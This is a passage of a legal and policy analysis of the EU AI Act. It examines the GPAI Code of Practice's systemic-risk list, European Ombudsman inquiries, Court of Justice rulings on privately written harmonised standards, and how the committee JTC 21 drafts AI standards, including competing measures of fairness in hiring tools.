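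The differences were larger on manipulation. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to its usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. By signing the Code, OpenAI still committed to defining tiers for manipulation. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

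A model framework or company policy can also change the definition. A Safety and Security Framework on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. This definition is simpler than Article 3(65) and potentially wider, because it omits both the link to high-impact capabilities and the market condition. The framework organises the assessment around "four primary risk categories", the same four as in the Code. A company that starts from such a document can still add other risks, but it has to identify them itself.

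Commitment 8 of the Code determines who within the company is responsible. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis that DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published in October, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the board or one of its committees supervises, the people who develop a model are responsible for its risks, other staff support them and monitor the risks, and auditors check the process. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

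DG CNECT finds that the commitment's allocation of responsibilities most needs clarifying, and offers a checklist based on practice in other safety-critical industries. This could improve decisions considerably, because an engineer who wants to delay a launch needs someone senior to hear the objection. But everyone in the arrangement, except perhaps an outside auditor, works for the company or sits on its board. They can judge whether colleagues applied the company's limit correctly, but they have no particular authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

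### The case for a short list, and Carey's objection

The best argument for the list of four risks is that no other EU law covers them at the level of the model. If an employer rejects a woman because of a biased summary, she can rely on equality and data protection law, and the AI Act has separate duties for high-risk hiring software. No comparable law requires a developer to find out whether its model can guide someone through making a nerve agent, and a right to complain afterwards does little for victims of a chemical attack. Skilled testers are also scarce, and testing for bias leaves them less time to test for weapons risks.

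This defence would be stronger if the other laws were fully in place. The Act's duties for high-risk hiring software now start only in December 2027, and they will fall mainly on companies such as the recruitment firms in the example, which cannot inspect how the model they bought was trained. Equality law helps people who suspect discrimination and can produce some evidence of it, but someone who never hears why a summary left out ten years of their experience is unlikely to have any.

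Carey objects more generally that developers help draft the rules, so the people who create the risk also help define it. He accepts that this is common in risk regulation but finds it odd for risks that are supposed to be so severe. Because developers are involved, he expects measurable risks to crowd out fundamental rights. He also worries that an industry can use a code of practice to promote its own idea of good conduct, as another scholar, Casey, has argued about online gambling.

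Carey's argument about influence is stronger than the one about measurement. Researchers have measured bias in language models for years, often by changing the name or gender in a question and comparing the answers. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether people are about to lose control of a model, and manipulation across long conversations is also difficult to measure. Yet the list includes both of these risks and omits discrimination, so the drafters did not simply pick the risks that are easiest to quantify.

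The Code's four risks match, almost one for one, the categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. This does not prove that OpenAI wrote the list. Recital 110 gives similar examples, and the chairs and OpenAI's staff read much of the same research. The chairs also kept manipulation after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, which they presumably would not have done if they had been copying the company. Still, leading developers are easier to persuade to sign the Code if its list mostly covers work they had already begun.

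Cautious drafters might also have left discrimination out to avoid a legal dispute they could lose. A code of practice cannot enlarge the Act, and discrimination may fail the condition that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. But Recital 110 names discriminatory content, so including discrimination would have been at least as defensible as leaving it out. Making it a fifth compulsory risk would have required every signatory to test for it and show the AI Office the results, though it would not have settled how much discrimination is acceptable. The available tests cost little compared with those for biological weapons.

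### What a signature is worth

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help providers demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55, providers can use it for this purpose only until there is a harmonised standard, and unlike such a standard, it gives no presumption of conformity. According to the Code's introduction, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

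If the AI Office thought a provider's tests for biological risk were too easy, but the provider had followed a harmonised standard that covered those tests, the Office would have to overcome the presumption that they were good enough. A provider that has followed the Code can use that as evidence. The Commission may find this evidence awkward to reject because it declared the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, but it remains free to conclude that the provider has breached Article 55. It can also find that a signatory has not done what the Code requires, for instance because its risk tiers are too vague to measure.

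In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that refuses to sign the Code compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information. In practice, refusing to sign therefore does not entirely free a company from dealing with the four risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Providers can also sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. GPAI Safeguards, an anonymous compliance website, counts 28 other providers that accepted the copyright provisions, though many signatories are small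 firms with no systemic-risk model. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were missing from the Commission's original list of signatories.

A company that already has a safety policy therefore gives up little by signing. It gets a more predictable relationship with the regulator and keeps control over its own risk tiers. Meta's refusal suggests that not every company finds these terms attractive, but it objected to having too many obligations, not to choosing its own limits.

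### The Ombudsman's energy case

A complaint about electricity use has tested whether anyone can make the Commission correct the Code. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure can base it on the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Code's documentation form is more lenient, because it lets a provider enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the figure because a hardware or computing supplier has not provided critical information.

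In October 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that MEP Sergey Lagodinsky had complained to the Ombudsman. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made the duty unenforceable. His argument looks strong, because a rough estimate of energy use needs little information. A training run on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six weeks, at the chips' rated power of 700 watts, would use about 7,000 megawatt-hours before cooling and other equipment. A company that can count its chips to report computing power can usually make this estimate too.

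Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. A campaigner who wanted discrimination added to the four risks would get the same answer. On that view, the Commission can appoint the drafters, organise their work and approve the result, but cannot correct individual items in it.

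The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026 into an alleged conflict between the Code and the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) makes it sound like a conflict between the Code and the Commission's guidelines, probably because the Ombudsman's announcement uses "guidelines" to mean the Code.

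Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act, which Lagodinsky had proposed so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU. She requested a meeting by 20 March. In July, while the inquiry was still open, Parliament and Council abolished the power to approve codes by implementing act, so that part of the complaint no longer mattered in practice.

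The European Ombudsman closed the case on 8 October 2026. Her announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), presents the outcome as an encouragement to the Commission. She cannot annul a document or order the Commission to change one, so the exemption in the form stands unless the Commission gets it changed.

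## Court rulings on privately written standards

Unlike the Ombudsman, the EU courts can give binding interpretations of a text and annul the Commission's decisions about it. They do not appear to have ruled yet on the Code of Practice or on any AI standard. But since 1958 the Court of Justice has ruled on what private bodies may do with public power, in disputes about scrap metal, crushed rock and toys. In these judgments, it has explained how a text written by a private association can become part of EU law.

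### The scrap-metal companies

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, wanted to stop expensive imported scrap from pushing up prices at home. Its executive, the High Authority, made companies that used scrap share the extra cost of imports. Two private companies in Brussels ran the scheme and worked out what each steelmaker owed.

In October 1956 the High Authority issued enforceable orders against two Italian sister companies, both called Meroni, for sums they had not paid. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, reconstructs the dispute from the court's files. The Meroni companies complained that nobody had properly explained how the sums were calculated. The High Authority answered that it had not given full reasons because it had delegated the task to the Brussels companies.

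The Court annulled both orders in 1958. If the High Authority had set the contributions itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish data so that a court could check the result. It could not avoid those duties by delegating the work. The Court also held that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can review against objective criteria. This rules out delegating a wide discretion to make policy, because doing so "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate".

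It would probably be lawful to have a private company calculate each steelmaker's contribution by multiplying its scrap purchases by a published price difference, but not to let the company set whatever contribution keeps the market stable. By the same reasoning, a standards committee could decide how to format a test report but not how much risk of serious injury the public should accept. That conclusion holds only if requesting a standard counts as delegating power, which is the main point in dispute.

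Patrin found that the companies had argued mostly about discrimination and misuse of power, and that the judges themselves raised the issue of the balance between institutions. One of the best-known limits on delegation in EU law was therefore something of a side issue in a payment dispute.

### A looser rule for EU agencies

The Court relaxed the *Meroni* rule in a 2014 ruling on the United Kingdom's challenge to the powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). In an emergency, ESMA can restrict short selling, which means selling shares one does not own in the hope of buying them more cheaply later. The British government argued that this power gave the agency very broad political discretion.

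The United Kingdom lost its challenge to the powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, lists the conditions that persuaded the judges. ESMA may act only if a threat to markets or financial stability has cross-border implications and national authorities have failed to deal with it. It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board and review its measures at least every three months. The Court found the powers "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review.

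Deciding whether a market is under threat takes considerable judgement, so the Court accepted more discretion than the wording of *Meroni* suggests. It also avoided applying *Romano*, an earlier ruling that seemed to bar agencies from making general rules. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) explains that *Romano* rested partly on a fear that courts could not supervise agencies, a concern that had lost force since the Lisbon Treaty.

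This does little to help CEN and CENELEC. The Court distinguished ESMA, which the EU legislature had created, from the private companies in *Meroni*. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and the treaty provisions that allow people to sue an EU agency do not mention them.

### The cracked youth centre

The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock to go under the floors. After construction, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the centre unusable, and repairs cost €1.5 million. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a European standard, EN 13242.

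CEN had written that standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission had published a reference to it in the Official Journal. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, since the Court's job is to interpret EU law. If the Court could not, national courts might interpret the same standard differently.

The Court held that it could interpret the standard. It had already interpreted measures from bodies outside the EU institutions when those measures implemented EU law, and had held that a measure need not be binding for it to do so. Once the Commission had published a reference to the standard, authorities had to presume that rock meeting the standard satisfied the EU's construction products directive. Sellers could then market it anywhere in the Union, and member states could not add requirements. Because the standard's wording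 determined which products got this advantage, the Court concluded that the standard "forms part of EU law". A manufacturer could prove compliance in other ways, but the Court did not think this removed the standard's legal effects.

The judges also relied on the Commission's role, describing the standard as "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". The Commission had specified the products and characteristics to cover. CEN had to get its work programme accepted, send annual progress reports with the latest drafts, and submit the final text so the Commission could confirm that it met the request. The Court did not say what would follow if the Commission monitored a standard badly.

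The ruling changed little for the parties. The standard governed access to the market, so it did not determine how an Irish judge should decide a contract claim. The judge could rely on tests done years after delivery and did not have to presume that the rock was fit for its purpose.

Some lawyers read the judgment narrowly. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that the phrase "part of Union law" concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend when the Court used the same idea in a different kind of case.

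### The toy-safety standards

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. These standards supported the EU's laws on toy safety and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused, because the standards bodies claimed copyright and because it saw no overriding public interest in releasing the texts. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed with the Commission.

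On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that result. The EU's access law lets the Commission withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The Court found such an interest because the standards formed part of EU law and the rule of law requires free access to the law. Without free access, a parent who suspects that a chemistry set is unsafe would struggle to check whether it meets the standards.

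The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset" of the system, while CEN and CENELEC stressed that their copyright was intact. Money was at stake because standards bodies rely on sales to pay for their work, as Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* points out.

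In December 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission over access requests. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they complained that the Commission had neither consulted them nor separately considered whether the public interest justified releasing international standards.

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on ISO's methods for measuring cigarette emissions, which EU tobacco law requires. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objects that the machines leave open the tiny filter holes that smokers' fingers and lips cover, and so record too little tar. The measuring method thus contains a judgement about whose exposure counts. *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that access to such standards must be "general, effective, without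 charge and non-discriminatory". *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reported that this applies even where intellectual property protects the text, and that the EU would be responsible for the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that the Court had again not ruled on whether copyright exists.

Taken together, the rulings give a text a different status depending on what the EU has done with it:

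| Text | Legal status | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, or finished standard that the Commission has not cited | No presumption of conformity; in the Commission's view, not part of EU law | The standards body's own rules apply |
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Part of EU law, with a presumption of conformity | The Commission must disclose it |
| Standard that EU law makes compulsory, such as the cigarette tests | Users have to apply it | Free and open to everyone |

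The Code of Practice does not fit any row of the table. It gives no presumption of conformity, which was central to the Court's reasoning in *James Elliott*, the case about Irish rock. The Court might still agree to interpret the Code, because it can interpret non-binding texts. If the Commission cites a harmonised standard for Article 55 in the Official Journal, what the standard says about systemic risk will probably become part of EU law.

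### Does the drafting have to be public too?

Many critics think that if a standard has the effects of law, people should be able to see and influence how it is made. ECOS, an environmental coalition that takes part in standardisation, complained in *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) that the process had hardly changed although standards now had clear legal effects. In *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (2017), Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin expected the Court to examine the legality of standards as well as their meaning, and reported that Parliament had called for more control and accountability. Campaigners have since used the rulings in a complaint about JTC 21. That complaint led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

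In its reply to that inquiry, the European Commission describes standardisation as a private activity based on consensus. It accepts that it must disclose cited standards. But a draft creates no presumption of conformity, so the Commission argues that it has no legal effect and that the 2024 ruling covers neither the draft nor the minutes of the meetings that produced it. It adds that it decides whether to cite a standard, that Parliament and member states can formally object, and that companies can comply in other ways.

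This last point is only partly convincing. The Meroni companies had to pay, whereas a maker of hiring software can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance by other means. But a national authority cannot ignore the presumption of conformity, and a job applicant has no say in how the company proves compliance. Even the company may have little choice. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* observes that following a standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

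The argument that draft standards can stay secret because they have no legal effect is better, and it follows from the Court's reasoning. But a draft law has no legal effect either, and that does not make it secret under EU law. In 2013 the Court of Justice made the Council reveal which governments had proposed which changes to a draft regulation. A request to know which employers sent which experts to JTC 21 is similar. However, the 2013 ruling concerned legislators, and the Court has never treated a standards committee as a legislator.

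In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules on standardisation that would repeal Regulation 1025/2012, as the title of Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026) shows. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the rules would allow interim outputs to support conformity. If legislators agree, some unfinished texts could gain a legal role, and the Commission could no longer say that nothing depends on them.

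Calling a standard "law" does little to help the critics on participation, because EU courts do not generally recognise an individual right to be heard before legislators adopt a general rule. The duty to let consumers, trade unions and small firms take part in standard-setting comes from Regulation 1025/2012, and legislators would have to create any stronger duty.

The Commission's claim that it takes the legal decision is correct but incomplete. After the Irish case, it moved the references to standards from the communications section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. But it also says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the legal requirements are met. That position is easier to accept for the chemistry of crushed rock than for a figure that defines "acceptable" risk. The Commission can be held to account for such a figure if it examines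 it and adopts it as its own. If it treats the figure as technical content, the committee has made the choice, and the arrangement starts to resemble the one in *Meroni*.

While the Irish case was still pending, Medzmariashvili's *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards* discussed whether the EU may delegate rule-making to standards bodies at all. The Advocate General, who advised the Court in the case, called the system a "controlled" delegation of legislative power. The judges avoided the word "delegation" and called the standard an implementing measure, so they did not have to decide whether *Meroni* applied.

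### Who could challenge a standard?

Suppose the Commission cites a standard under which hiring software passes if it shortlists women at no less than 80% of the rate for equally qualified men. A tool that shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 equally qualified women passes, because its rate for women is 83% of its rate for men. A woman it rejected believes the standard permits discrimination and wants a court to strike it down.

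Someone who objects to a harmonised standard cannot easily sue CEN and CENELEC in the EU courts, because they are private organisations and the treaty lets those courts review the acts of EU institutions, bodies and agencies. The Court of Justice has interpreted a harmonised standard but has never annulled one. The General Court accepted in 2017, in a case about lawnmowers, that the Commission's decision to cite a standard can be challenged. But the challenger normally has only two months from publication, and must show that the decision concerns them directly, and perhaps individually as well. Most people learn of a standard long after that deadline, or never.

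Her other route is to sue the employer at home and persuade the national judge to ask the Court of Justice whether the citation was valid. The judge will ask only if the answer affects the case, and it may not, because equality law applies whether or not the software met the standard. She could therefore win her claim without changing the 80% rule. A member state or Parliament is better placed to challenge the citation because it would not have to prove any personal concern, but neither is obliged to do so.

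Even if a claimant has the right to sue, it is unsettled how closely judges should review the standard. They might ask only whether the Commission had checked it properly, or they might examine the 80% figure themselves. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be "provided for by law", and no court has decided whether a cited standard is law in that sense. In 2012 the Court held that rules on intercepting boats involved "essential elements" that only legislators may settle, but no court has decided whether the same is true of a figure such as 80%.

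A standard can also incorporate another text by reference. The Irish standard referred to a separate sulphur test, which CEN had adopted without any request from the Commission. The Court did not have to decide whether that test was also part of EU law, because it held that the Irish judge could accept other evidence. If a future AI standard refers to an uncited ISO document for its definition of unfair bias, a court may have to decide whether the public has a right to read that document and who can contest it.

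## The Ombudsman's inquiry into who writes Europe's AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the groups that had objected to the consultancies working on the Code of Practice, filed the complaint about JTC 21. It concerns standards for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and none of these standards defines systemic risk. How JTC 21 works still matters for systemic-risk models because the AI Act lets the Commission request a standard for those too, and CEN and CENELEC would be obvious candidates to write it.

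### A request for names and minutes

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that since cited standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, the people who write them should work under rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. Such rules would make the committee's minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations public, and would require consultants to name their clients. Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted the Commission to do more to balance the interests represented.

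The Commission answered the request for documents in late August. It said that its digital department, DG CNECT, did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. Yet the Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in one AI Office unit, and a few elsewhere, can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its papers. EU access law covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession. It is debatable whether an official who reads minutes on someone else's platform has "received" them. If not, the Commission can follow the committee closely without holding papers the public could request. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of the refusal but did not, so nobody tested the point.

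Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025), her office noted that the standards bodies would have to make broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones. She can investigate only EU institutions and bodies, so the inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision of JTC 21, not the committee itself. She sent the Commission 13 questions, and it replied in February 2026, describing the process in some detail.

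### How JTC 21 writes a standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, appoint experts to its working groups, which draft the texts. The groups work by consensus, which in standardisation means that nobody keeps up a serious objection, even if some experts disagree. This gives some power to any expert who keeps objecting, and more to those whose employers pay them to attend every meeting.

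A standard that the Commission has requested normally goes through five steps:

1. A working group agrees on a draft.
2. The national bodies open a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment.
3. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
5. The Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

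Outside organisations can take part in JTC 21 but cannot vote. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

Drafting is confidential until the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC's internal rules say that working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct also asks participants not to reveal who said what, or whom that person works for, unless the official minutes record it or the person consents. An engineer may speak more frankly about a test's weaknesses if competitors cannot quote the remark, but the same rule also protects an engineer who argues for a weak test because the employer's product would fail a strong one.

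The enquiry makes the draft public fairly late. DIN (2026) took comments on the draft quality management standard from 20 February to 20 April and sold copies from €149.80, though people can usually read drafts free online while an enquiry is open. Commenters see the proposed text, but not which alternatives the working group rejected or who opposed them.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. An official's explanation of what Article 9 requires can still influence a clause as much as a vote would, particularly because the Commission will later accept or reject the standard.

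### Counting the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. In March the committee's inclusiveness group surveyed the committee's experts. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of them.

The two figures could both be correct, although they appear to contradict each other. The campaigners counted members of the committee and classed consultants as industry. The questionnaire covered the committee's working groups, and respondents stated which interests they represented, so the result depends on who replied and how they saw themselves. For example, a group of 100 experts might include 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public authorities and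 civil society. Industry has 55% of that group if the consultants count as industry, while the other side has 60% if they count as independents.

Outsiders cannot easily check either count. The membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the full survey results are on the platform that requires a login. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients, and that information would show which count is more accurate.

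Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads Working Group 2. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. All four receive EU money for their work on standards, from an average of €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. That money has to cover standards on every subject, so an AI company can still afford to send more people to more meetings.

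The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that the work needs technical skill and that companies are the main users of standards. This argument is persuasive for a clause on how to log a system's errors, but less so for one on how many errors the public should accept.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of risk

ISO and IEC had already published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which JTC 21 could use as a starting point. Many companies hoped this standard would satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products.

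The Commission examined the standard and rejected it for this purpose. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, typically on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, and mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

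Suppose a video-interview tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year because they stammer. The company selling it expects two complaints, costing €10,000 each, and a repair would cost €300,000. An expected loss of €20,000 hardly justifies the repair if risk means a threat to the company's objectives. But if risk means harm to people, the starting point is the 200 applicants who lost a fair chance of a job, most of whom will never complain.

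ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society, and a company could make fair treatment one of its objectives. But the standard gives companies more discretion over both than Article 17 does. In its comparison, the British standards body BSI (2026) describes several of the standard's controls as "selectable" and finds nothing in the standard on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

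In its decision, the Commission put the people affected by AI ahead of the convenience of companies that already had an ISO certificate. This was a normative choice as well as a legal one, and the Commission could cite the Act's definition of risk in support. JTC 21 then wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, which makes it the first standard to give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

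CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but this overstates the effect of a text about governance, documentation and control of a product's life cycle. A provider can have excellent procedures and still set a poor limit on bias. The harder choices about limits and measures are left to other standards, most of which JTC 21 has yet to finish.

### Two fair shortlists

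One of these is prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, which the standards bodies opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the standard will help determine how providers test for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it gives no measure of bias.

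Napolitano points to two rulings that Facebook's algorithm discriminates in how it delivers job advertisements. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued one in February 2025, and France's equality regulator issued the other that October. Both followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a striking gender gap in who saw the advertisements. The AI Act lists targeted job advertising and the filtering of applications as high-risk uses, so the bias standard will matter for such tools.

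Here is an invented case. A hundred men and a hundred women apply to be mechanics, and the employer counts anyone with five years' experience as qualified. It can buy either of two tools:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Tool A's shortlist | 48, all qualified | 24, all qualified |
| Tool B's shortlist | 36, all qualified | 36, of whom 30 are qualified |

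One common measure of fairness compares the share of each group that is shortlisted. Tool A fails because it shortlists 48% of the men and 24% of the women, while Tool B passes because it shortlists 36% of each.

Another measure compares the chances of *qualified* men and women. Tool A passes because it selects 80% of each group. Tool B fails because it selects every qualified woman but only 60% of qualified men.

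Both measures are defensible. An employer that trusts its test of experience will prefer the second, because it treats equally good candidates equally. A woman whom garages had refused to train for years could object that the experience test carries old discrimination into the new tool, and that comparing overall rates at least exposes the problem. A third tool could satisfy both measures by shortlisting 48 men and 48 women, but half of those women would be unqualified, so the employer would probably reject it.

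People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which measure to use, so more data would not settle the question. EU equality law does not supply a formula either. It prohibits a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify it, and judges decide that case by case.

A standard could require one measure, in which case JTC 21 would choose between the two groups of applicants. It could instead require providers to report several measures and justify the one they rely on. The provider would then make that choice, and a company with Tool A would have an interest in relying on the second measure.

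### What the Commission looks for

The Commission says its own staff will review the AI standards, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It tried out the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials read all the drafts. The main problems they found were with the standards' level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together.

Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements, which is hard to do in a clause on fairness. A reviewer could fault the clause "The provider shall prevent unfair bias" because it leaves almost everything to the provider. The clause "Selection rates for men and women shall differ by no more than five percentage points" is clear, but a reviewer could fault it for interpreting what the law means by discrimination. In practice the Commission will have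 to tolerate some interpretation, because a standard that only repeated the Act would be of little use.

Under a third item on the checklist, requirements should concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company behind it. This is also hard to reconcile with a quality management standard, which is almost entirely about the company. The Commission still cited EN 18286, so it presumably applies the checklist with some flexibility.

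If the Commission finds a standard deficient, it can refuse to cite it and consider writing common specifications, its own technical rules under Article 41. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, though it was considering guidance to fill gaps left by late standards. If it did write them, it would have to choose between the same measures of fairness, but Parliament and the courts could hold it directly responsible for the choice.

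### No maladministration

Anjinho was not fully satisfied with the Commission's reply. In a letter of 30 April 2026, which her office published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors JTC 21. But she considered it a significant issue that the public could not see agendas, minutes or the list of participants, given the standards' legal status and potential impact on fundamental rights. The Court's ruling on finished standards had left open whether the public interest might also require these papers to be disclosed. She asked for a meeting to establish which legal instruments the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

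The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process, it subjects the resulting standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so.

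The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 over its concept of risk gives some support to the finding that review is substantive, because it went beyond checking the drafting. But the Act defines risk and provides no measure of fairness, and most of the problems the Commission reported from its February 2025 review concerned form. Even a well-administered process can leave the most contested choices to a committee that meets in private.

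The Commission probably has more influence over that committee than it suggests. It told Anjinho that the standards bodies are private and their rules of procedure are internal matters. Yet its request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have ensured that small firms and civil society can take part effectively. A future request could also ask them to publish the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC could refuse such a request, but the Commission helps to fund them and decides whether to cite their work. Legislators could also impose such rules. Adach (2026) notes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission's proposal for a new standardisation law contains transparency and inclusiveness requirements.

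The Commission's main objection to using its expert-group rules is weaker than it looks. It says those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge JTC 21 needs. But that declaration is for people whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity. Companies can join expert groups as companies, and are then named in a public register. JTC 21 could therefore publish affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission is also concerned about the standards bodies' income, but publishing a list of names would hardly affect that, unlike publishing drafts that they might later sell.

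By Bovens's test, the inquiry made the Commission somewhat accountable, though publicity was the only sanction the Ombudswoman could impose. The inquiry did not require the experts who will choose a measure of fairness to explain anything.

### One standard out of many

CEN and CENELEC are well behind schedule on the AI standards. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, and replaced that request in 2025, after the Act had become law. In October 2025 the two organisations agreed on emergency measures. A draft that passes the vote at the enquiry stage can now skip the final vote, and a small group of experts took over the six most delayed texts.

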